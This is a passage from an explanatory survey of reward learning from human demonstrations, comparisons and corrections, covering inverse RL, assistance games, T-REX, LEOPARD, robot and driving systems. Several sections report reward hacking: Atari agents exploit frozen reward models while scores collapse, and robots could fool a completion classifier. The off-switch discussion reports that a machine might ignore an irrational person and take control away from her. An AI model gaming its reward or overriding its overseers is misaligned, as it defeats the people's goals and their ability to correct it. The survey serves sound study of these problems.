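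Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such facts. They present the claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated as a conjecture, and complexity measured by program length depends on the programming language. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

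The argument also applies to comparisons, because choosing between two clips is a kind of behaviour. A rater who always picked the clip she liked less would give the same answers as someone with the opposite preferences who always picked the clip she liked more.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann's own answer is to add assumptions. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour alone. An algorithm could use similar assumptions, for instance that people rarely act against their interests in simple situations. Evans and colleagues took this approach in 2015, specifying a few possible biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferring these together with the person's preferences.

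Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated people plan, without specifying their biases. One version first learned from tasks whose rewards were known, and another started from the assumption that people are nearly optimal. Learning the biases gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong ones. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

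Evidence about how a person reached a decision could also help identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites, but either would explain the call. Knowing whether Alice was thinking about the cards or about Bob's behaviour would show which goal she had. To learn this from her brain, however, a scientist would need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents winning, and working that out requires further assumptions.

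It might also be enough to find a reward that leads to good policies, even if it isn't the true one. Skalse and colleagues show that, if the environment stays the same, most kinds of data are sufficient for finding an optimal policy, with the exception of error-free comparisons. This largely answers the worry about potential shaping. It is a weaker reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, because maximising the opposite of a person's true reward would be disastrous for her. A reward of 1 for whatever she does is much safer, but a machine that maximised it would copy her mistakes too. That may be acceptable if the goal is imitation, but it gives the machine no way to help her do better.

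### Assistance games

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced a mathematical model called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching, whereas here the person knows that the machine is learning and may choose actions that teach it about the reward.

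For example, suppose an automated car has to infer whether its owner minds paying a euro as much as losing one minute or three. On the trip from the first section, where the free back road takes ten minutes longer than the €3 motorway, she would normally take the motorway in either case, so the car would learn nothing. Suppose the car will then make ten trips for her, each time choosing between a 20-minute road with a €5 toll and a free 30-minute road. If she minds a euro as much as three minutes, the toll road is 5 points worse on every trip, and she would lose 50 points if the car always chose it. She can prevent this by taking the back road once while the car is observing her. She loses 1 point by doing so, but would lose 7 if she minded a euro only as much as one minute, so the car can infer that she minds it as much as three.

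The car also has to treat her choice as teaching. If it treated the choice as an ordinary one, it would infer that she minds spending a euro at least as much as spending 3⅓ minutes, which overstates how much she minds spending money. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues raise a different limitation, which is that the method learns to act in line with people's values without producing any explicit account of those values.

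Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. If its plan is equally likely to be 1 point worse than stopping or 3 points better, carrying on without waiting for a person is worth 1 point on average. Waiting for a person who presses the off switch only when the plan is bad raises the average to 1.5. The average is still 1.29 if the person follows the noisy-choice model.

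But if she presses the switch at random, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the machine would do better to ignore her. So how much it defers to her depends on how rational it assumes she is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. They warn that a robot that served people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from an irrational person.

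## Combining demonstrations with comparisons

A demonstration carries more information than a comparison, but its quality depends on the demonstrator's skill. People also don't always act the way they want a machine to act. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 study suggesting that people want an automated car to drive more timidly than they do.

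Comparisons avoid both problems, but each provides at most one bit of information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that a person provides only a few hundred bits an hour by making comparisons. Raters can also judge only what the agent produces, so they can teach it little if it never happens to play well.

### Demonstrations as a prior over rewards

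DemPref, which Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, uses demonstrations for a rough estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the reward of a trajectory τ is w · f(τ), and here the weight vector w has length at most 1. All such weights are equally plausible at first. After the demonstrations, the robot's belief about the weights is

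b₀(w) ∝ exp( β w · Σ f(τ) ), with the sum running over the demonstrations.

β expresses how reliable the demonstrations are. The robot then shows the person pairs of trajectories. Each answer q to a question Q updates the belief by Bayes' theorem:

bₙ₊₁(w) ∝ P(q | Q, w) bₙ(w),

where P(q | Q, w) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The formula for b₀ leaves out the partition function, although that also depends on w. It therefore favours weights that give the demonstrations a high score, even if other trajectories would score higher still. This is quick to compute but crude, and the questions have to correct it.

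Palan and colleagues chose questions by a rule called volume removal, which looks for pairs where either answer is equally likely on the current evidence. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the rule has an absurd best choice: two identical trajectories. They replace it with the expected information gain,

H(q) − average of H(q | w) over the plausible weights,

where H is the entropy in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the robot. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the choice difficult.

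The driver from the discussion of Bayesian IRL illustrates the difference. She either minds unpaved roads or doesn't mind them at all, and both are equally plausible. The robot can ask her to compare route A with one of three alternatives:

| Route A compared with | Chance she picks A if she minds unpaved roads | Chance if she doesn't | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
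| An identical route | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Route B, with 4 km unpaved | 75% | 14% | 0.494 | 0.30 bits |
| Route B with 12 km unpaved | 99.9% | 14% | 0.491 | 0.69 bits |

The two rules put the questions in opposite orders. The last question is the most informative because one of the two possible drivers could answer it very easily.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three. The robot can also use the information-gain rule to decide when to stop. It subtracts a penalty from each question's expected gain and stops asking once the best remaining question has a negative value. However, easy questions can make people think the robot has learned less than it has, a drawback Bıyık and colleagues mention from later research.

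They also argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has some idea of the reward. The proof holds strictly only for a single question, because a robot that doesn't plan ahead may choose a poor series of questions. In simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

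Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a Fetch robot to reach a target while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person trained it once with Bayesian IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 volume-removal questions. The researchers chose these amounts so that both methods would learn a simulated user's reward about equally well. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.0201 for both). The IRL robot often did not reach for the target. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the tests than in training. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained that each question took 45 seconds to generate.

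The evidence that the demonstration helped comes from simulations, because no participant trained the robot with questions alone. On three tasks, matching the results of one demonstration plus ten questions took 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration. On the simulated Fetch arm, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, probably because good demonstrations are hard to produce there and poor ones shift the robot's belief about the reward in the wrong direction. In a refinement of the method, the person ranks her own demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

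DemPref relies on its designers to know which features matter to people. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) instead learn the features from the behaviours people choose to try out while customising a robot.

### Demonstrations as a starting policy

Ibarz and colleagues use demonstrations mainly to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward model. Their agent first learns to imitate an expert game tester from three to nine recorded episodes of an Atari game. It then trains by RLHF, while an annotator keeps comparing new 1.7-second clips of its play. The demonstrations stay in the training data throughout, and a loss term pushes the value of the expert's action above those of other actions.

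In one version, the demonstrations also help train the reward. The algorithm pairs clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labels the demonstrations as better.

In most of the experiments, a program judged the comparisons by the game's score. With only about 1,100 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it has to explore a long way before it scores. Across the games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

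The demonstrations hurt performance in the racing game Enduro, where every trained agent outperformed the expert, who played relatively poorly. Phasing out the imitation term raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on their own by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. The new agents exploited loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation when the reward model kept receiving new comparisons during training.

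Human annotators produced clearly worse results than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better results only in Beam Rider. They mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs and also had different goals from the games' designers. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball pass to get an easy hit after the restart.

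### Ranked demonstrations

Standard IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a learner that maximises it will usually do no better than the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Suppose a driver records trips of 40, 35 and 30 minutes and ranks the shorter ones higher. A reward that falls with every minute explains her ranking, and it scores a 20-minute route she has never driven above all three trips. But other rewards may fit the ranking equally well. If she drove faster on the shorter trips, a reward for speed would also explain it, and would favour reckless driving.

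Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), takes 12 Atari demonstrations ranked from worst to best and cuts them into thousands of pairs of short clips. In each pair, it labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, although this will sometimes be wrong. It trains a reward model on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the model's output without further human help.

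The next table compares T-REX's scores with those from the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues, whose agents learned from demonstrations, simulated comparisons and automatic labels. The scores are only roughly comparable because the agents used different algorithms and had different amounts of practice.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Human expert's average | Agent trained on the expert's demonstrations and comparisons |
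|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 16,204 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 38 | 85 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 641 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 71,023 | 35,000 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −8 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 89,210 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 74,374 | 500 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, including Space Invaders, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. But its demonstrations came from partly trained agents, and most were far worse than the human expert's play. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly. The agent did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

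A policy trained on a learned reward can outperform a poor demonstrator more easily than a good one. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε at each step, its estimate of any policy's discounted total reward is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The best policy under the learned reward therefore falls at most 2ε/(1 − γ) short of the true best. That policy is certain to beat a demonstrator who falls further short, but may do worse than a near-perfect one.

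T-REX also needs a ranking, which in most of the experiments came from the true score. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare the demonstrations instead, the majority choice matched the score on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. On simulated robots, it also worked reasonably well without a human ranking, when a learner's later attempts were assumed to be better than its earlier ones.

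D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), is another way to avoid human rankings. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise, and ranks the noisier runs lower. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks. For example, a few random movements might free a stuck robot. The paper adds that both methods train the policy on a fixed reward, which can fail in states missing from the demonstrations. The frozen reward models in the Atari study had a similar weakness.

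### One likelihood for both

Demonstrations and comparisons can also train a single neural-network reward at the same time. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, treat every piece of feedback as a partial ranking of trajectories. Their method, LEOPARD, gives each trajectory τ that ranks above others the probability

exp( βR(τ) ) / ( exp( βR(τ) ) + Σ exp( βR(τ′) ) ), with the sum running over the trajectories τ′ ranked below it.

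In a comparison, only one trajectory ranks below τ, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration ranks above all the trajectories the agent has produced so far and above any worse demonstrations. If a demonstration scores 3 and the agent's three trajectories score 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives the demonstration a probability of 76% with β = 1. Maximum-entropy IRL needs a sum over every possible trajectory, whereas LEOPARD sums only over those already observed. The method can also learn from demonstrations of what not to do, by ranking them below the agent's behaviour.

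The likelihood is the product of all these probabilities. LEOPARD fits the reward by maximizing this likelihood, with a penalty on rewards that jump from one step to the next. It then trains the agent on the reward, collects new trajectories and comparisons, and repeats. The framework doesn't yet cover corrections such as a person pushing a robot's arm, which the next section discusses.

The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs per method, and compared it with two baselines. The first, AILP, combines adversarial imitation with comparisons. The second uses deep IRL (maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network) to learn a reward from demonstrations, then fine-tunes it on comparisons. The mixed data contained half as many demonstrations as the demonstration-only data and half as many comparisons as the comparison-only data.

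| Average final score | Two-legged running robot | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, mixed data | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| AILP, mixed data | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Deep IRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
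| Deep IRL, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

The baseline figures are the best from several training settings, and the Cliff Walking averages leave out runs that failed badly.

LEOPARD easily beat both baselines on mixed data, but the baselines were weak. Deep IRL followed by fine-tuning on comparisons scored lower on every task than deep IRL with demonstrations alone. The combined method had only half as many demonstrations, but fine-tuning may also have erased some of what it had learned from them, a risk that Brown, Ek and Mullins point out.

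The case for mixing is less clear in LEOPARD's own results. Mixed data did much better than comparisons alone in Cliff Walking and on the four-legged robot. It scored higher than demonstrations alone on only two tasks, and both differences were within the margin of error. Demonstrations may have looked unusually good here, since they came from agents trained on the true reward. Human demonstrators are less reliable, as the Fetch study found.

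### When demonstrators and raters want different things

The simulated demonstrators and raters in these tests shared the same reward, but real ones may not. For example, a driver might leave small gaps to the car in front but prefer clips in which an automated car leaves large ones. The gap the automated car learns to leave then depends on how the method combines the demonstrations with the comparisons.

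In DemPref, a person's answers to comparison questions can gradually outweigh their demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues usually set β, which controls the weight of each demonstration, to 0.02, so one demonstration has little influence compared with a series of clear answers. A higher β or more demonstrations would make it harder for the answers to correct small differences between what the person demonstrated and what they prefer.

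In the Atari method, the demonstrations train the policy directly, so the imitation term keeps pulling the car towards small gaps no matter how well the reward model has learned that the driver prefers large ones. LEOPARD has a related problem because it assumes that a demonstration is better than anything the agent does. Once the car has learned to leave large gaps, the demonstrations count as evidence against its new behaviour. T-REX avoids this if the driver ranks her demonstrations, since she can put those with the smallest gaps at the bottom.

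Language-model developers usually train on example answers first and comparisons second, though some methods covered later train on both together. Training on comparisons second tends to let raters' preferences prevail where they conflict with the examples. That order suits the driver if the clips show everything that matters to her. But a demonstrator may know something the rater can't see. If she brakes for a child standing just outside the frame, a rater who sees only the clip may prefer the car that kept going.

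## Robots: from expert control to learned reward models

### The Stanford helicopter

Radio-controlled helicopters were one of the first hard tests of IRL outside a simulator. They are unstable, their aerodynamics are difficult to model, and a bad policy can end in a crash. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) applied Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm to a helicopter about 1.4 metres long. They wrote a target path for each manoeuvre by hand. The reward penalised 24 quantities, including the squared distance from the path and the squared change in each control since the last time step. The algorithm was meant to infer the weight of each quantity from a pilot's recorded flight.

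In practice, many of the weights the algorithm tried produced controllers that were unsafe to fly. The researchers therefore adjusted the weights by hand, looking for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. Their first controller for flips made the helicopter oscillate, unlike the pilot, so they raised the penalty for changing the controls quickly. Maximum-entropy IRL adjusts its penalties in the same direction, but here the researchers decided which weights to change and by how much.

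To turn the reward into control commands, the researchers approximated the helicopter's physics as linear near the current flight path. With this approximation and a quadratic reward, the Bellman equation has an exact solution, which sets each control in proportion to the current errors. The algorithm solved the equation, simulated the resulting flight, made a new approximation around that flight and solved the equation again.

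The helicopter flew continuous flips, rolls and funnels, in which it circled sideways at a steep tilt with its tail or nose pointing at the centre. In one test it completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

Writing down the target path was harder for other manoeuvres. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, and every path that the researchers wrote for it failed. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the path from demonstrations instead. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they used the best five or so. They could not simply average these flights, because the pilot reached the top of a loop at a different time in each one, and the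 average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. They modelled every demonstration as an imperfect copy of one intended path z:

y(j) = z(tⱼ) + d(j) + noise

z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

Here y(j) is the helicopter's recorded state and controls at moment j of a demonstration, tⱼ is the matching point on the intended path, and d(j) is a slow, unintended drift in position. The function f predicts what the helicopter will do next, and b(t) corrects f's errors at that point in the manoeuvre. The algorithm alternates between estimating the path while holding the timing fixed and aligning the timing while holding the path fixed. The researchers could also add the kind of advice a student pilot gets, such as to keep a flip in one place.

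The reward then penalised deviation from the inferred path. The researchers still chose its weights by hand, but a wide range of weights worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly the path. The controller planned the next two seconds of flight twenty times a second, using values computed in advance for everything after that. In strong wind, this let the helicopter complete manoeuvres it could not finish with a controller computed entirely before take-off.

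The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. It also flew two airshows, each a rapid sequence of more than ten manoeuvres. Its typical position error was 3.29 metres on its first flight of one airshow, and improving the model of its physics with data from its own flights reduced this to 1.75 metres. It landed 25 times with the engine off, without damage. After demonstrations of ordinary flips, it also performed "chaos", flipping repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis at about 320 degrees a second.

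The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in the demonstrations. It could do so because his errors varied from flight to flight, which let the algorithm separate them from the path he intended. If he had made the same error every time, the algorithm would have treated it as part of that path. An inferred path is also less reusable than a reward for flying well in general, because the path for a loop doesn't help with flying a roll. Most new manoeuvres needed new demonstrations, although teaching one took less than an hour.

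### Learning from a push

Someone working beside a robot arm may want to correct one thing about its movement without demonstrating the whole task. Robots that are safe to touch traditionally gave way to a push and then returned to their original plan, so the person had to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong.

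Their method first bends the robot's planned trajectory τ_R smoothly in the direction of the push, which gives a corrected trajectory τ_H. It then updates the reward weights w and plans the rest of the movement again:

new w = old w + α( f(τ_H) − f(τ_R) ),

where f gives a trajectory's feature totals and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug, and its reward gives no weight to height. The plan passes through ten points whose heights add up to 5 metres, and a push lowers the total to 4 metres. With α = 0.5, the weight on height changes from 0 to −0.5, so every metre now costs half a point and the robot keeps the mug lower for the rest of the trip.

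The rule comes from the noisy-choice model, with a penalty for effort added to the reward of each corrected trajectory. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the partition function using the reward of the robot's current plan, which leaves exp( w · (f(τ_H) − f(τ_R)) ) multiplied by an effort term that doesn't depend on w. With a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights, the most probable w is the one given by the rule. Unlike with the Bradley–Terry model, the steps don't shrink as the weights come to predict the person's choice. This does little harm if people stop pushing once the robot moves as they want.

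Ten people tested the method on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. They pushed the arm to make it keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. In all three tasks, they used less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot than with one that returned to its original plan, and the learning robot performed the task better (p < 0.0001 for each measure overall). On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find the learning robot any more predictable.

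The test was easier than ordinary use would be. The researchers told participants what to want, and the reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. With more features, a single push can change several at once. If lowering the mug also brings it closer to a laptop, the rule will add a preference for being near laptops.

DemPref and many other methods also need designers to list the relevant features in advance. Dennler and colleagues instead learn features from what people try while browsing. They asked 25 people to design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost items, choosing from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. A neural network learned features that place the behaviours a person tried close together and the ones they ignored further away. When 42 other people ranked behaviours, these features made it possible to learn their preferences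 with fewer interactions than features derived from the behaviours alone. However, the method can't distinguish an option someone dislikes from one they overlooked.

People can also choose the comparisons themselves. A robot that asks its own questions gains at most one bit from each answer on average. But a person who knows what they want can pick a pair for which the robot assigned the right answer a probability of only 25%, and that answer provides two bits. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) found in simulations that an ideal teacher needed about half as many rounds as a robot choosing its own questions. The advantage shrank when four teachers took turns, because none of them knew what the others had taught.

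Mirenzi and Admoni's remedy is to have the learner show the teacher a comparison that the learner can already answer. In a study with 101 people and a simulated second teacher, the learner's final reward was most accurate when it chose these comparisons to correct the teacher's mistaken picture of what the learner knew. When only the rounds that participants taught were counted, this was better than giving them no information, but no better than showing them a summary of what the learner had inferred.

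### Scoring candidate routes through traffic

A self-driving car can't learn by trying out dangerous manoeuvres on a public road. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system developed at the self-driving company Motional. DriveIRL generates a varied set of possible trajectories, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter, scores the rest with a neural network and follows the highest-scoring one.

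Only the scoring is learned, from more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Training uses maximum-entropy IRL, but the partition function covers only the candidates on the list, so it can be computed exactly. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to what the human driver did, excluding any that would have hit another road user.

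Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, where other cars cut in or braked abruptly and hotel guests got in and out of vehicles. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Motional, reports that DriveIRL drove comfortably and much as a person would, but that the safety driver had to take over several times. The safety filter helped substantially. The list of candidate trajectories was another weakness, because most of them braked or accelerated too much for the situation, and sometimes none was suitable.

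TreeIRL builds a better list by simulating many sequences of actions and exploring the promising ones further. The search mainly determines whether the car should slow down, and the learned score determines how gently. Tomov and colleagues trained the score on 1,360 hours of driving. They gave less weight to the later part of each trajectory because human drivers often respond to events that nobody could have predicted a few seconds earlier, such as a light turning green, and a model trained to match those responses could learn the wrong behavior.

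TreeIRL achieved the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and similarity to human driving among the planners tested, both in simulation and over more than 500 miles of autonomous driving around Las Vegas. It controlled only the car's speed along its lane. The distance is far too short to measure crash rates, since human drivers usually cover hundreds of thousands of miles between reported crashes.

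### Rewards that measure progress

Many recent reward models for robots take video as input and estimate how far a task has progressed. In a successful demonstration, later frames are usually closer to the goal, so each frame's timestamp can serve as its label, and nobody has to compare clips.

The main difficulty is generalising to new scenes. According to *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose vision-language models can score progress without extra training, but their scores are inconsistent from one moment to the next. Dedicated models are more accurate but need a lot of data. SARM used over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding a T-shirt, and ReWiND needed demonstrations of 20 tasks in the environment where the robot would work. RoboMeter and RoboReward, two general reward models from 2026, learned from large collections that include failures as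 well as successes. They distinguish good attempts from bad ones well on familiar tasks, but need further training for a new task, which can take eight hours on one graphics processor. This account comes from developers of a rival method, who tested only ReWiND of the four models named here.

Their own method, FLORA, learns a reward from five demonstrations. It works in three steps:

1. A vision system finds the gripper and the relevant objects in each video and tracks points on them in three dimensions. This discards colours, backgrounds and camera angles, and keeps only how the objects move relative to one another.
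2. A language model, GPT-4.1, writes short programs that calculate progress from these movements. An optimiser tunes the numbers in each program, such as how close the gripper must be to count as holding the lid.
3. The method scores each program on whether its estimates rise over time and whether it recognises the stages of the task. The language model sees the results for the best programs and writes improved versions.

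Three demonstrations are for tuning a program, and two are for checking that it works on examples it was not tuned on. The whole process takes one to eight hours per task.

FLORA uses the estimated progress as the potential in potential shaping. The robot earns points when progress rises and loses them when it falls, in addition to a reward for completing the task. The progress points alone give the same total to a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment as to one that never touches it, so FLORA adds milestone bonuses that the robot keeps after a setback. If there are four milestones and the object falls when the task is 80% complete, the robot keeps three bonuses.

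Xu and colleagues prove that these additions leave the best policy unchanged, and conclude that the method rules out reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward). But the proof covers only the additions. In the physical robot experiments, a trained classifier decided whether the task was complete, so a robot that fooled the classifier would still be rewarded.

The physical tests used a seven-joint Franka arm and three tasks. For each task, the robot practised by reinforcement learning for an hour, starting with five demonstrations, or 20 for the light bulb task. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded after 20, 40 and 60 minutes.

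| Task | Completion reward only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a hinged box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Inserting a peg in a tight hole | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb and putting it down | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

ReWiND caught up on the first two tasks within 40 minutes, so FLORA was only faster there. FLORA's advantage was larger when the researchers reused the finished rewards on altered versions of the box task. They moved the box by 5 or 10 cm, turned the camera by almost 45 degrees, or used one of two boxes with a different colour, texture and size. After 30 minutes of practice on each version, robots trained with FLORA succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts. Those trained with ReWiND succeeded in at most 10, and in none on three of the five versions.

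In simulation, FLORA's policies succeeded 96% of the time on four simple tasks and 42% on four difficult ones, nearly twice the rate of the best alternative on the difficult tasks. The researchers also tested whether the rewards ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts correctly. FLORA's rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the simulator's own reward, compared with 0.53 for ReWiND.

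When the researchers replaced the written program with a neural network, the estimates followed the course of successful attempts slightly better (a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97) but ranked attempts less accurately (0.60 instead of 0.80). A reward can therefore fit successful demonstrations almost perfectly and still score failed attempts inaccurately.

Five demonstrations are enough only if they are varied and reasonably good. On one simulated task, the researchers collected all five with the objects in an eighth of their usual range of positions. When they then moved the objects elsewhere, the ranking correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.17. It fell to 0.13 when all five demonstrations were clumsy, but barely changed when only three were clumsy.

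The method also assumes that a task never requires undoing progress. If a peg jams, the robot must pull it partly out before trying again, which lowers its reward. It regains that reward when the peg goes in, so the best policy doesn't change, but Xu and colleagues expect the immediate penalty to discourage the robot from pulling the peg out. A task with several valid orders, such as attaching the four legs of a table, causes a similar problem if the demonstrations all use the same order.

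### Why large robot policies still copy demonstrations

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives such models as a prominent example of end-to-end design, in which one trained model replaces separate programs for perception, planning and control. Developers still train them mostly by behaviour cloning, which lets them combine recordings of many tasks in one training set and doesn't require a robot to move while the model learns.

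Practice on physical robots is much slower. FLORA's robots had half an hour for each version of the box. At that rate, a robot would need 500 hours to practise 1,000 tasks, and the scene has to be reset between attempts. Simulated practice is faster, but the policy can learn the simulator's mistakes. Tomov and colleagues give an example from driving. If the other cars in a simulator always react in time, the policy may learn to ignore the risk of being hit from behind. If they only replay recorded journeys and can't react, it may give that risk too much weight.

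A learned reward makes practice more productive. In the FLORA experiments, a robot rewarded only for finishing could not open the box after an hour, while one also rewarded for progress succeeded in every attempt after 20 minutes. Both started with the same demonstrations. The study did not include a cloned policy, so it doesn't show how much practice improves on copying the demonstrations alone.

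A learned reward can also help detect failure. A cloned policy outputs actions but doesn't estimate whether the task is going well. If a progress score stalls or falls, the robot could stop and call for help. For this to work, the reward must separate failures from successes in unfamiliar scenes. When the simulated objects were in new positions, the average gap between FLORA's scores for successful and failed attempts narrowed from 0.80 to 0.46, and ReWiND's from 0.16 to 0.03. FLORA's scores also become less reliable when something blocks the camera's view of the objects.

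If a large robot policy gives each action a probability, DPO can in principle train it on human comparisons without a separate reward model, as it does with language models. But fair comparisons are harder to collect for robots than for language models, which can simply answer the same prompt twice. A robot has to repeat the task from the same starting position, and small differences in how someone resets the objects can affect the result. A correction needs only one attempt. If a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, developers can add the person's actions to the training data, as in DAgger, or use them as evidence about the reward, as Bajcsy and colleagues did with people's pushes on the robot.

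## Route recommendation in Google Maps

Every trip made with a navigation app demonstrates a choice of route, so these apps can record millions of demonstrations, while robot laboratories often have only a few dozen for a task. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used such trips to learn how the app should score roads. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2024, and in August 2026 Rawat and Rust still described the work as the largest published real-world application of IRL.

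The task resembles the one Ziebart and colleagues studied with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, but the network is several hundred times as large. Each of the about 200 million states worldwide is a road segment, and each action is a move onto a connected segment. The reward depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. Barnes and colleagues learned the reward from 110 million trips and kept another 10 million for testing, all from a two-week period. The average drive was 9.7 km and covered about 100 segments.

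The whole road network was too large to train on at once, so the researchers divided it into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider every reasonable route between a trip's start and end. The researchers also merged road segments where a driver has no choice of turn and split up junctions with unusually many exits. These changes made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.

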